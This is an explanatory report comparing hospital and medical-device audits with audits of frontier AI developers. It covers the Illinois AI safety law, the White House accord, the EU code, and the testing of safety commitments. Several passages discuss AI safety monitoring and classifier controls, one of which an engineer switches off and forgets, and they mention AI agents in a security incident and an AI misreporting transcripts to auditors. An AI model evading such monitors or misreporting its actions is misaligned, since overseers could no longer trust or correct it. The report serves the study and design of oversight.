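Joint Commission surveyors use the tracer method, in which they follow one patient's care through the hospital and compare it with the hospital's written policies. The surveyor usually picks a current patient who has passed through several departments, such as a 70-year-old woman who arrived with a broken hip, had surgery and is now taking a drug to prevent blood clots.

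The surveyor reads her medical record and then walks the route she took. In the emergency department, they ask a nurse how staff record allergies, and check whether hers are in the record. In the operating theatre, they ask how the team confirms that it has the right patient and the right hip. On the ward, they watch a nurse give the next dose of the drug. If the hospital's policy says nurses must check a patient's wristband first, the surveyor checks whether this nurse does.

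If a nurse doesn't follow the policy, the surveyor watches other nurses or visits another ward to find out whether the problem is widespread. The surveyor may also find that nurses follow the policy but that it has a gap. For example, it may not specify who tells the ward that a patient's dose has changed.

The tracer method has an advantage over a financial walkthrough because the surveyor can watch part of the procedure as it happens, on a patient the staff didn't choose. But surveyors can follow only a few patients, and the staff know someone is watching.

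### Whether surveys help patients

Barnett and colleagues (2017) measured what happens to patients while surveyors are in the hospital. Using Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed between 2008 and 2012, they compared about 245,000 patients admitted during survey weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. Because the surveys were unannounced, hospitals couldn't schedule patients around them, and the two groups were very similar.

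Among patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the survey-week patients, with a plausible range of about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was larger, at 0.38 points, or about 6% fewer deaths.

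Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in the other outcomes they measured, including one type of infection and deaths after cardiac arrest. They suspect that doctors and nurses are more vigilant when someone is watching, according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*.

The result suggests that outside scrutiny can save lives, but that the improvement disappears when the surveyors leave. If so, surveyors see better care than patients normally get, even when their visits are unannounced.

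Lam and colleagues looked for longer-lasting benefits. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The results in the table are adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
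| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patient ratings were statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths missed the strict threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than hospitals accredited by other organizations.

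State agencies inspected the comparison group too, so the study didn't test whether inspection works. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, suggests that accreditation surveys and state surveys may have become similar in method and effectiveness.

The surgeon Pellegrini argues the Joint Commission's side in the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), saying that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. The Joint Commission's group included 216 major teaching hospitals, which treat the sickest patients, and the state-reviewed group had none. The billing data also didn't show how severely ill each patient was. Small hospitals rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical result depended almost entirely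 on hip replacements.

These objections are reasonable. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and patients' other illnesses, but adjustment is unreliable when one group has no hospitals of a given type. However, they also note that hospitals with more money are more likely to seek accreditation, which should make accreditation look better than it is.

Pellegrini then applies the 0.4-point gap in medical deaths to more than three million patients and calculates that there were 12,000 fewer deaths in Joint Commission hospitals. But if the hospitals are too different to compare, as he argues, the comparison can't show that accreditation saved 12,000 lives either.

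The Joint Commission's own review of 170 published articles classed only four as negative, 22 as neutral and nine as mixed, which leaves about 80% in favour of accreditation. However, Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier research measured whether hospitals followed recommended processes, many of which the Joint Commission emphasises and checks. Accredited hospitals are therefore likely to do well on those measures.

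Later studies of patient outcomes are more favourable than Lam and colleagues' findings, but not consistently. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found none, and no study found an overall negative effect. Only studies of American and Danish programmes linked accreditation to lower death rates.

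*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that fewer patients in South Korea died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke after their hospitals gained accreditation. This before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of accreditation from general improvements in treatment. Another Korean study, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, found somewhat fewer deaths from heart attacks in accredited hospitals, but no improvement in readmissions or length of stay.

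*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group and found no significant gains and a possible rise in deaths. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but the researchers doubt this fully explains the rise, because deaths from heart attacks increased too.

Accreditation may help patients a little in some countries, but the evidence is too weak to show how much, or whether the benefit justifies the cost.

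### What medicine adds to the financial method

Device auditors can test the product itself. A laboratory can check whether the gel in an implant matches the technical file, however good the company's paperwork is. But auditors don't do this as often as they could. EU law requires notified bodies to check some devices, but FDA instructs its investigators in its manual not to collect physical samples routinely, because they can usually prove a violation of the quality rules from records alone. Relying on records makes sense for proving violations, but it wouldn't help much against a company like PIP, whose records were part of the deception.

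Medical auditors also make more use of unannounced visits than financial auditors, whose visits companies know about in advance. Surprise gives staff no time to hide evidence such as a drum of silicone. Staff can still be more careful while the auditor is there, as the drop in hospital deaths suggests, so auditors also need records from ordinary weeks.

Finally, medical device regulators receive reports of harm after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers must tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and FDA can respond by sending investigators before the next scheduled visit. FDA also re-examines some high-risk devices eight to twelve months after approving them, partly because poorly controlled changes to a new device often lead to complaints.

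Some manufacturers use a private auditor whose work several countries' regulators accept, so FDA skips its routine inspections of them. If the auditor finds fraud or a threat to public health, it must tell the regulators within five working days of finishing the audit. Reports of harm can bring a problem to light between audits, but they work best when the harm is quick and obvious, as with the infusion pump. They work less well in a case like PIP's, where a woman had no way of knowing what was inside her implant.

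## What do laws and agreements ask auditors of AI developers to check?

Auditors of AI developers have much less guidance than financial auditors, who test a company's controls under PCAOB rules, or medical device auditors, who use ISO 13485. Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of frontier developers, and its requirement doesn't start until 2028. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire auditors sooner, under a nonbinding one-page accord. In the European Union, developers that follow an official code must let outsiders test their models, which is different from auditing.

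### Who the Illinois law covers, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual audit of every "large frontier developer". The term covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

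Governor JB Pritzker appears to have signed the law on 6 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) gives that date, and the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that he signed the bill on a Monday, which 6 July was. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

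The Act's duties start on different dates. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The duty to have a safety protocol, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, begins on 1 January 2028. The annual audit begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. LegiScan's summary lists the audits and then gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, which could be mistaken for the date the audits begin.

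The Act doesn't set a deadline for the audit or specify what period it must cover. A company that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not publish a report until well into 2029. If the auditor starts in January 2028, it will have almost no record to test for compliance with the Illinois framework duty. The first audits may therefore resemble a technology company's Type 1 report, which covers only the design of its controls.

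### What the auditor has to conclude

The Illinois audit checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

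The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements, but it is unclear whether a company with a material deviation can still be in substantial compliance. Suppose a company releases six models in a year and, for one of them, skips a weapons test that its framework promised. One auditor might report substantial compliance with a single deviation, and another might report that the company had failed to comply. Auditors have less discretion under PCAOB rules, because one material weakness means an adverse opinion. For readers of the Illinois reports, the deviations will probably be more useful than the overall verdict.

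The report must also include a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. An auditor could use this part to examine design effectiveness as well as operating effectiveness. The Act doesn't specify whether the audit should provide limited or reasonable assurance, so it is less clear how much evidence the auditor needs. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants use that phrase for standards on auditing financial statements, and AI safety has no equally established standards.

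This is mostly a compliance audit. The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds or a limit on acceptable risk. A company could set a threshold that no model will reach for ten years and still comply.

One provision does bring the audit closer to an adequacy review. The section that the auditor checks bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, meaning roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If a company publishes a claim that its model gives no meaningful help to someone building a weapon, the auditor has to consider whether that is misleading. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor can ask whether the company had good grounds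 for its claim, which is easier than working out how dangerous the model is.

### Competence, access and publication

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by working with such experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest.

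The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The Act doesn't mention direct access to models or interviews with staff, although an auditor couldn't do a proper walkthrough without talking to them. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

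A file that explains how to get past a model's weapons filters, for example, shouldn't be on an auditor's laptop. But if auditors can't keep notes or copies, it will be hard for anyone to check later whether the evidence supported their conclusion. PCAOB inspectors check financial audits by reading the auditors' files.

Employees who talk to the auditor have some protection. The Act bars retaliation against safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't list outside auditors. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, no matter whom they tell. An engineer who tells the auditor that the company skipped a required test is therefore clearly protected, but one who says the model is dangerous even though the company followed every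 rule may not be.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally describe what it removed and why. The public could learn more from this than from a financial audit, since financial auditors report most deficiencies privately. How much the public learns depends on the redactions, and the Act entitles state officials to see only the redacted version.

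Only the state's attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. The emergency management agency can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

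### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and other AI security failures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

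1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
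4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The third layer is a check of operating effectiveness. If a company intends to monitor only its largest model, and does so, the auditor can report that the monitoring operates as intended without considering whether the company should monitor its other models too. The third layer also doesn't mention the company's published safety protocol, so an auditor could do everything it describes without finding out whether the company ran the tests it had promised. The accord therefore requires less than a full compliance audit, and it doesn't require an adequacy review.

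The term "auditor or evaluator" is also loose. One company might hire an accounting firm to sample its records, while another hires hackers to attack its filters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, partly because the accord doesn't define independence or an assessor's qualifications. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

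The companies are not legally bound to do any of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former US Treasury official who worked on binding agreements with companies, notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

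The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

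The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will hire them a month before the standards are due, which could be useful if the auditors point out early that a standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write a standard will later be checking their own work.

Illinois would let a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state Act, but only if the rule requires equivalent audits and incident reporting. The accord imposes no requirements, so it shouldn't qualify.

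### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows both and adds the mandatory audit. Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent audit requirement in the California or New York law.

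Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with the disclosure rule by saying so. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the developer is following it.

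Legislators in both states had considered requiring audits. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, presumably to give auditors time to develop their methods, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill that September. In New York, the sponsors' first version of the RAISE Act required an annual audit, but they removed the requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

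California and New York may still benefit from the Illinois audits. The largest developers will probably use one framework for all three states, and anyone can read the published reports. If an auditor in Illinois finds that a company broke its framework, California's attorney general could use that finding to start an investigation.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show they meet the Act's requirements by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

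Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model to look for risks they missed.

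These outside evaluators test the model but don't have to check whether the company followed its protocol. The code leaves that to the company, which must regularly assess whether it has kept to its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. The evaluators' tests provide evidence about adequacy, but the developer makes the first judgement, which the Commission can then challenge.

Neither the EU nor Illinois has one outsider both test what a model can do and check whether the company followed its own rules. An EU evaluator might find that a model can help make a nerve agent, which an Illinois auditor could miss. But the Illinois auditor might find that the company knew this and released the model without the approval its rules required.

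### Models below the threshold

The Illinois threshold may miss some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

Anthropic easily passes the revenue test, with $4.6 billion in 2025 according to the figures the Council on Foreign Relations article cites. If it has trained even one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, as Kaplan's "most" suggests, it is a large frontier developer and will need an audit. But the framework that the auditor checks only has to apply to the company's "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold, so the auditor could give Anthropic a clean report without looking at a smaller model that is just as dangerous.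 A company with no model above the threshold wouldn't need an audit.

The operations count includes later training as well as the original run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If the developer then adds 10^25 operations of further training, the new version is a frontier model under the Act, even if it is only slightly more capable than the old one.

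The gap will grow if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed for a given level of capability fell by two thirds a year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3 × 10^25 in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. It would then be well below the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily tell which models are above the computing threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. The disclosure statement that developers file in Illinois doesn't have to include the amount of computing used, although the state agency can ask for more information on the form. The agency could easily improve the form by asking for every model's operations count.

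The gap may be smaller than the legal definitions suggest. A developer may prefer to use one framework for all its powerful models, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But the company could limit the framework to larger models at any time. Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

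A lower threshold, like the EU's, would cover more models, including many harmless ones. A threshold based on capabilities would pick out dangerous models more accurately, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

### Whether audits should be mandatory

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that a company can abandon a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that companies will do more safety work only if safety failures cost them more than slowing down would, because that work takes money, staff and computing they could use to improve their models. A legal duty also applies to every large developer, so a careful company doesn't fall behind by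 paying for an audit that its rivals skip.

Pritzker justified a state law by saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a federal one. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, should require independent verification and make companies record each decision when they make it. Such records would help auditors a lot, because they can't test a control that left no record.

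*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the industry accord as a step towards self-regulation. Just after signing the accord, Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, which is also an argument against the accord's own audits.

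A stronger objection is that the methods for evaluating AI systems aren't ready. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods. If the law still requires a report every year, companies may get reassuring documents that mean little. This is a serious problem for adequacy reviews, but it matters less for the compliance audit that Illinois requires, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test before release even if that test wasn't the best possible one.

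Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers. The Illinois revenue test largely avoids this, and the SEC is similarly proposing to keep audits of financial controls only for the largest companies.

Mandatory audits could weaken the protocols themselves, and this is the objection Illinois has done least to answer. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and a good auditor will find violations that officials would have missed, so the easiest way for a company to avoid fines is to promise less. Illinois requires developers to cover all ten topics and publish reasons for material changes, which makes weaker commitments easier to notice, but a company can cover every topic and still commit to very little. To prevent that, legislators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and then set minimum safety requirements.

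## Can an AI developer's safety protocol be tested in the same way?

Auditors can test much of an AI developer's safety protocol the way they test a manufacturer's payment checks. They can find out whether the right people signed a document, whether staff ran a test before release and whether a filter stayed on. But these tests can't establish that a model is safe enough, because experts don't agree on how to measure safety.

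The method is new to AI. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on checking whether a developer follows its own protocol, so they wrote some, borrowing heavily from finance and information security.

### From a promise to a test

An auditor first has to turn the protocol's promises into something they can check. The easiest way is to grade the developer on each promise as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. Outsiders can easily match these grades to the protocol. But two auditors may read a vague promise differently, and a grade gives the developer's staff little idea of what to fix.

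A more thorough way is to work out what must be true for the company to keep each promise, then specify controls that make it true. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Their sample controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the main threats every quarter. The auditor then tests a random selection of the controls. This approach costs more, and the company may have to rewrite the controls whenever it changes its protocol. Anthropic changed its protocol several times in 2026.

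Auditors can also rate a process's maturity on a five-level scale. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, it makes few forecasts or none. At level 3, the usual target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in their decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best forecasters, and the auditor can recalculate the scores. Homewood and colleagues think such a scale is probably more than a compliance review needs, because the company would have to define several levels when only the passing one matters.

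### One commitment as an audit

In its policy, Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them, or to track any noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. This promise suits the control method well.

Suppose a company with this commitment reports that classifiers screen every conversation with its public models for help with biological weapons, except those of approved users such as vaccine researchers. The objective is for that description to stay true, or for readers to find out when it stops being true. Anthropic's policy doesn't list controls for this, so the company would have to write some. It might choose these:

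- An engineer who wants to loosen or switch off a classifier must get a colleague's approval through a ticket, an entry in the company's system for tracking work.
- Staff give each exempt user an expiry date and note the reason for the exemption.
- A named employee compares the live settings with the Risk Report every week and logs any difference.
- Before the next report, a senior manager decides which differences to publish and writes down why.

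Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence an auditor could use into four tiers. The table applies them to this example.

| Tier | What it includes | What the auditor might use here | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, managers' signed statements, published documents | The Risk Report and the name of the person responsible for the classifiers | Whether that person does the work |
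| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails and tickets | The approval rule and a year of tickets | Changes that nobody wrote a ticket for |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, meetings, message threads | A walkthrough of one change with the engineer who made it | Changes that staff forget or hide |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, test results, access to models | The log of all classifier changes, and the auditor's own attempts to get past the classifiers | Changes that never reached the log |

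The tiers lower in the table generally provide better evidence but expose more of the company's secrets. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could start with structural evidence alone, or add procedural evidence and some staff interviews. They think a leading developer could manage either in its first review. For this commitment, structural evidence would be close to useless, because the auditor would learn who is responsible for the classifiers but not whether the classifiers were on.

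With fuller access, the auditor would start with a walkthrough. She might follow a change that an engineer made because a classifier kept blocking chemistry students. She would ask who approved it and what they looked at beforehand. She might discover that the control's design is flawed because the weekly comparison covers the company's own app but not the cloud platforms that also sell access to its models.

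To test whether the approval rule operated all year, the auditor should start from the system log, which includes changes that nobody approved, and look for a matching ticket for each change. If she started from the tickets, she would probably find an approval on nearly every one, because engineers write tickets to get approval. If the log contains 140 changes, she doesn't need to sample them, because a computer can match them all in seconds. She would still read some of the tickets to judge whether the approver had a good reason. She would also send test questions from an ordinary customer account to confirm that the live classifiers block them.

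Suppose 139 of 140 changes have a ticket, and the other was made during an outage, when an engineer switched off the classifier on one cloud platform and forgot to turn it back on for nine days. The weekly comparison didn't detect this, and the next Risk Report didn't mention it.

The approval control clearly failed. Whether the company also broke its public commitment depends on whether the lapse was "noteworthy". The company might argue that it was not, because the platform carries only 1% of its traffic. But financial auditors grade a flaw by what could have gone wrong, and that approach makes sense here too, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unscreened route to the model.

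If all 140 changes had tickets, the auditor could report that the classifiers operated as described. She still wouldn't know whether they would stop a skilled attacker, which is a question for an adequacy review.

### Which commitments test well

Promises about dates, signatures and access are the easiest to audit. Anthropic must publish each of its Risk Reports on schedule and with the required approvals. Each report must be no more than 30 days out of date when published, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version. An auditor can check this from approval records and access logs. Tests before release are also easy to audit, because a computer normally logs when each test ran and on which version of the model. The auditor should also confirm that the company released that version, not a later one.

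A deadline is harder to audit when the company decides when the countdown begins. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those of models it has already analysed. An auditor can count the days, but the company could delay the determination. The auditor might find from meeting notes and messages that the company's researchers had reached the same conclusion weeks earlier.

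Other commitments depend on words such as "sufficient", "strong" or "promptly". Homewood and colleagues warn that auditing vague promises can become box-ticking, because almost anything a company does will satisfy them. They recommend rewriting such promises as rules that require a specific action under stated conditions. In an earlier version of its policy, for instance, Anthropic wrote that it "may" seek outside expert advice before its final decisions. A better rule would specify when it must. Until companies make such changes, an auditor can report that a promise is too vague to assess, which is more useful than giving the company the benefit of the doubt.

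Sometimes a company provides a benchmark. Anthropic, for example, promises that its new classifiers will be at least as robust as its first ones. An auditor could have the same team attack both sets and compare the results, which is much easier than deciding whether the new classifiers are robust enough. For a fair comparison, the team would need attacks that the company hadn't already trained either set to resist.

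Some commitments produce few cases to check. If a developer releases six models in a year, an auditor can examine all six and know what happened. But six is a small sample for predicting how the company will behave next year. Under a formula that financial auditors can use for samples, six releases without a failure give only 47% confidence that the underlying failure rate is below 10%.

Some commitments apply only in emergencies that may never have happened. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has a model that could automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If that situation hasn't arisen, the auditor has no decisions to sample. She can still check whether anyone is watching for these conditions and whether staff have missed a time when they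 were arguably met. She can also ask for a drill, which would show whether staff know what to do, but not whether executives would delay a product worth billions of dollars.

An auditor may also find a commitment that nobody knows how to carry out. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a safety margin for models scaled up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its techniques. An auditor could have correctly reported a breach, but staff couldn't have fixed it by following the procedure more carefully.

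### Four levels of assurance

What an auditor can find depends heavily on time and access. The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. They describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with filters on or off, and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
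| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

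At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model and reads what the company provides. They might find that the model readily writes working attack software, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policy. But they take most of the company's statements on trust, so they would miss a gap between the documents and what staff do. They would also miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out. Fortune (2026) likens this level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

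At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff across several departments and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor could find that the company ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring score, or that managers approved a release before the tests had finished. The auditor would still miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in systems that weren't sampled.

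Illinois doesn't require a particular level, but its auditors will probably need something close to AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor can't tell whether staff follow the written procedures. An AAL-2 audit could cost at least as much as the state's maximum fine for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough one.

An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also tracks how the company uses its computing power, because a large unexplained amount could mean a hidden training run. This should expose most concealment, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company, or a country, will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would check the company's chips and records for tampering, and employees could earn a reward for reporting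 hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits could one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Auditors at the higher levels also look at more of the company, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly secured internal server. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

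### What became of the forecasts

Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. As of early December, no published audit appears to carry the AAL-2 label, although someone may have done similar work privately or under another name.

The closest recent example may be a review at OpenAI by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Their staff spent three weeks on site examining how the company monitors its AI agents, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a story in The Decoder. Examining an internal system on site goes beyond AAL-1, but the reviewers concentrated on one safeguard, while AAL-2 takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly.

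Brundage has also founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes these audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for pilot audits, but the institute doesn't intend to become a large auditor itself.

AAL-3 looks unlikely to be ready by early 2027. The forecast assumed that significant investment would begin soon, but the White House accord gives companies until the end of 2026 just to hire an outside auditor.

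The cost estimates may be too low as well. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which pay for access to AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. An entire AAL-1 audit might cost that much. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR needed AI to read them. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. A routine audit should need less, because an auditor can sample records, whereas METR had to reconstruct a complicated event.

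If an AI reads the transcripts, the auditor relies on one AI system's account of what another did. Hall and Thompson note that METR's own report raised doubts about this. A sensible check would be for people to read a random sample of the transcripts and count how often the AI missed or misreported something important.

### Whether anyone can measure "safe enough"

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with finance is that financial auditors can check a company's accounts against outside evidence, such as its bank's records, but auditors have nothing similar for checking whether a model is safe enough.

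The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this test, an auditor would need numbers for both. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits in its first year. One expert puts the chance that it helps to cause a million deaths that year at 1 in 100,000, and another puts it at 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is 10 on the first estimate and 10,000 on the second. If each life is worth $10 million, the expected harm is either $100 million or $100 billion. The model passes easily on the first estimate but fails on the second, and the auditor can't show which expert is right.

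Accounts contain estimates too, such as how many borrowers will repay a bank, but the auditor can compare last year's estimate with what borrowers repaid. An auditor of a safety protocol learns very little from a year without a catastrophe, because both experts thought that was by far the most likely outcome.

Developers have trouble judging whether a model has crossed the thresholds they set, let alone how much risk it poses overall. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling this threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

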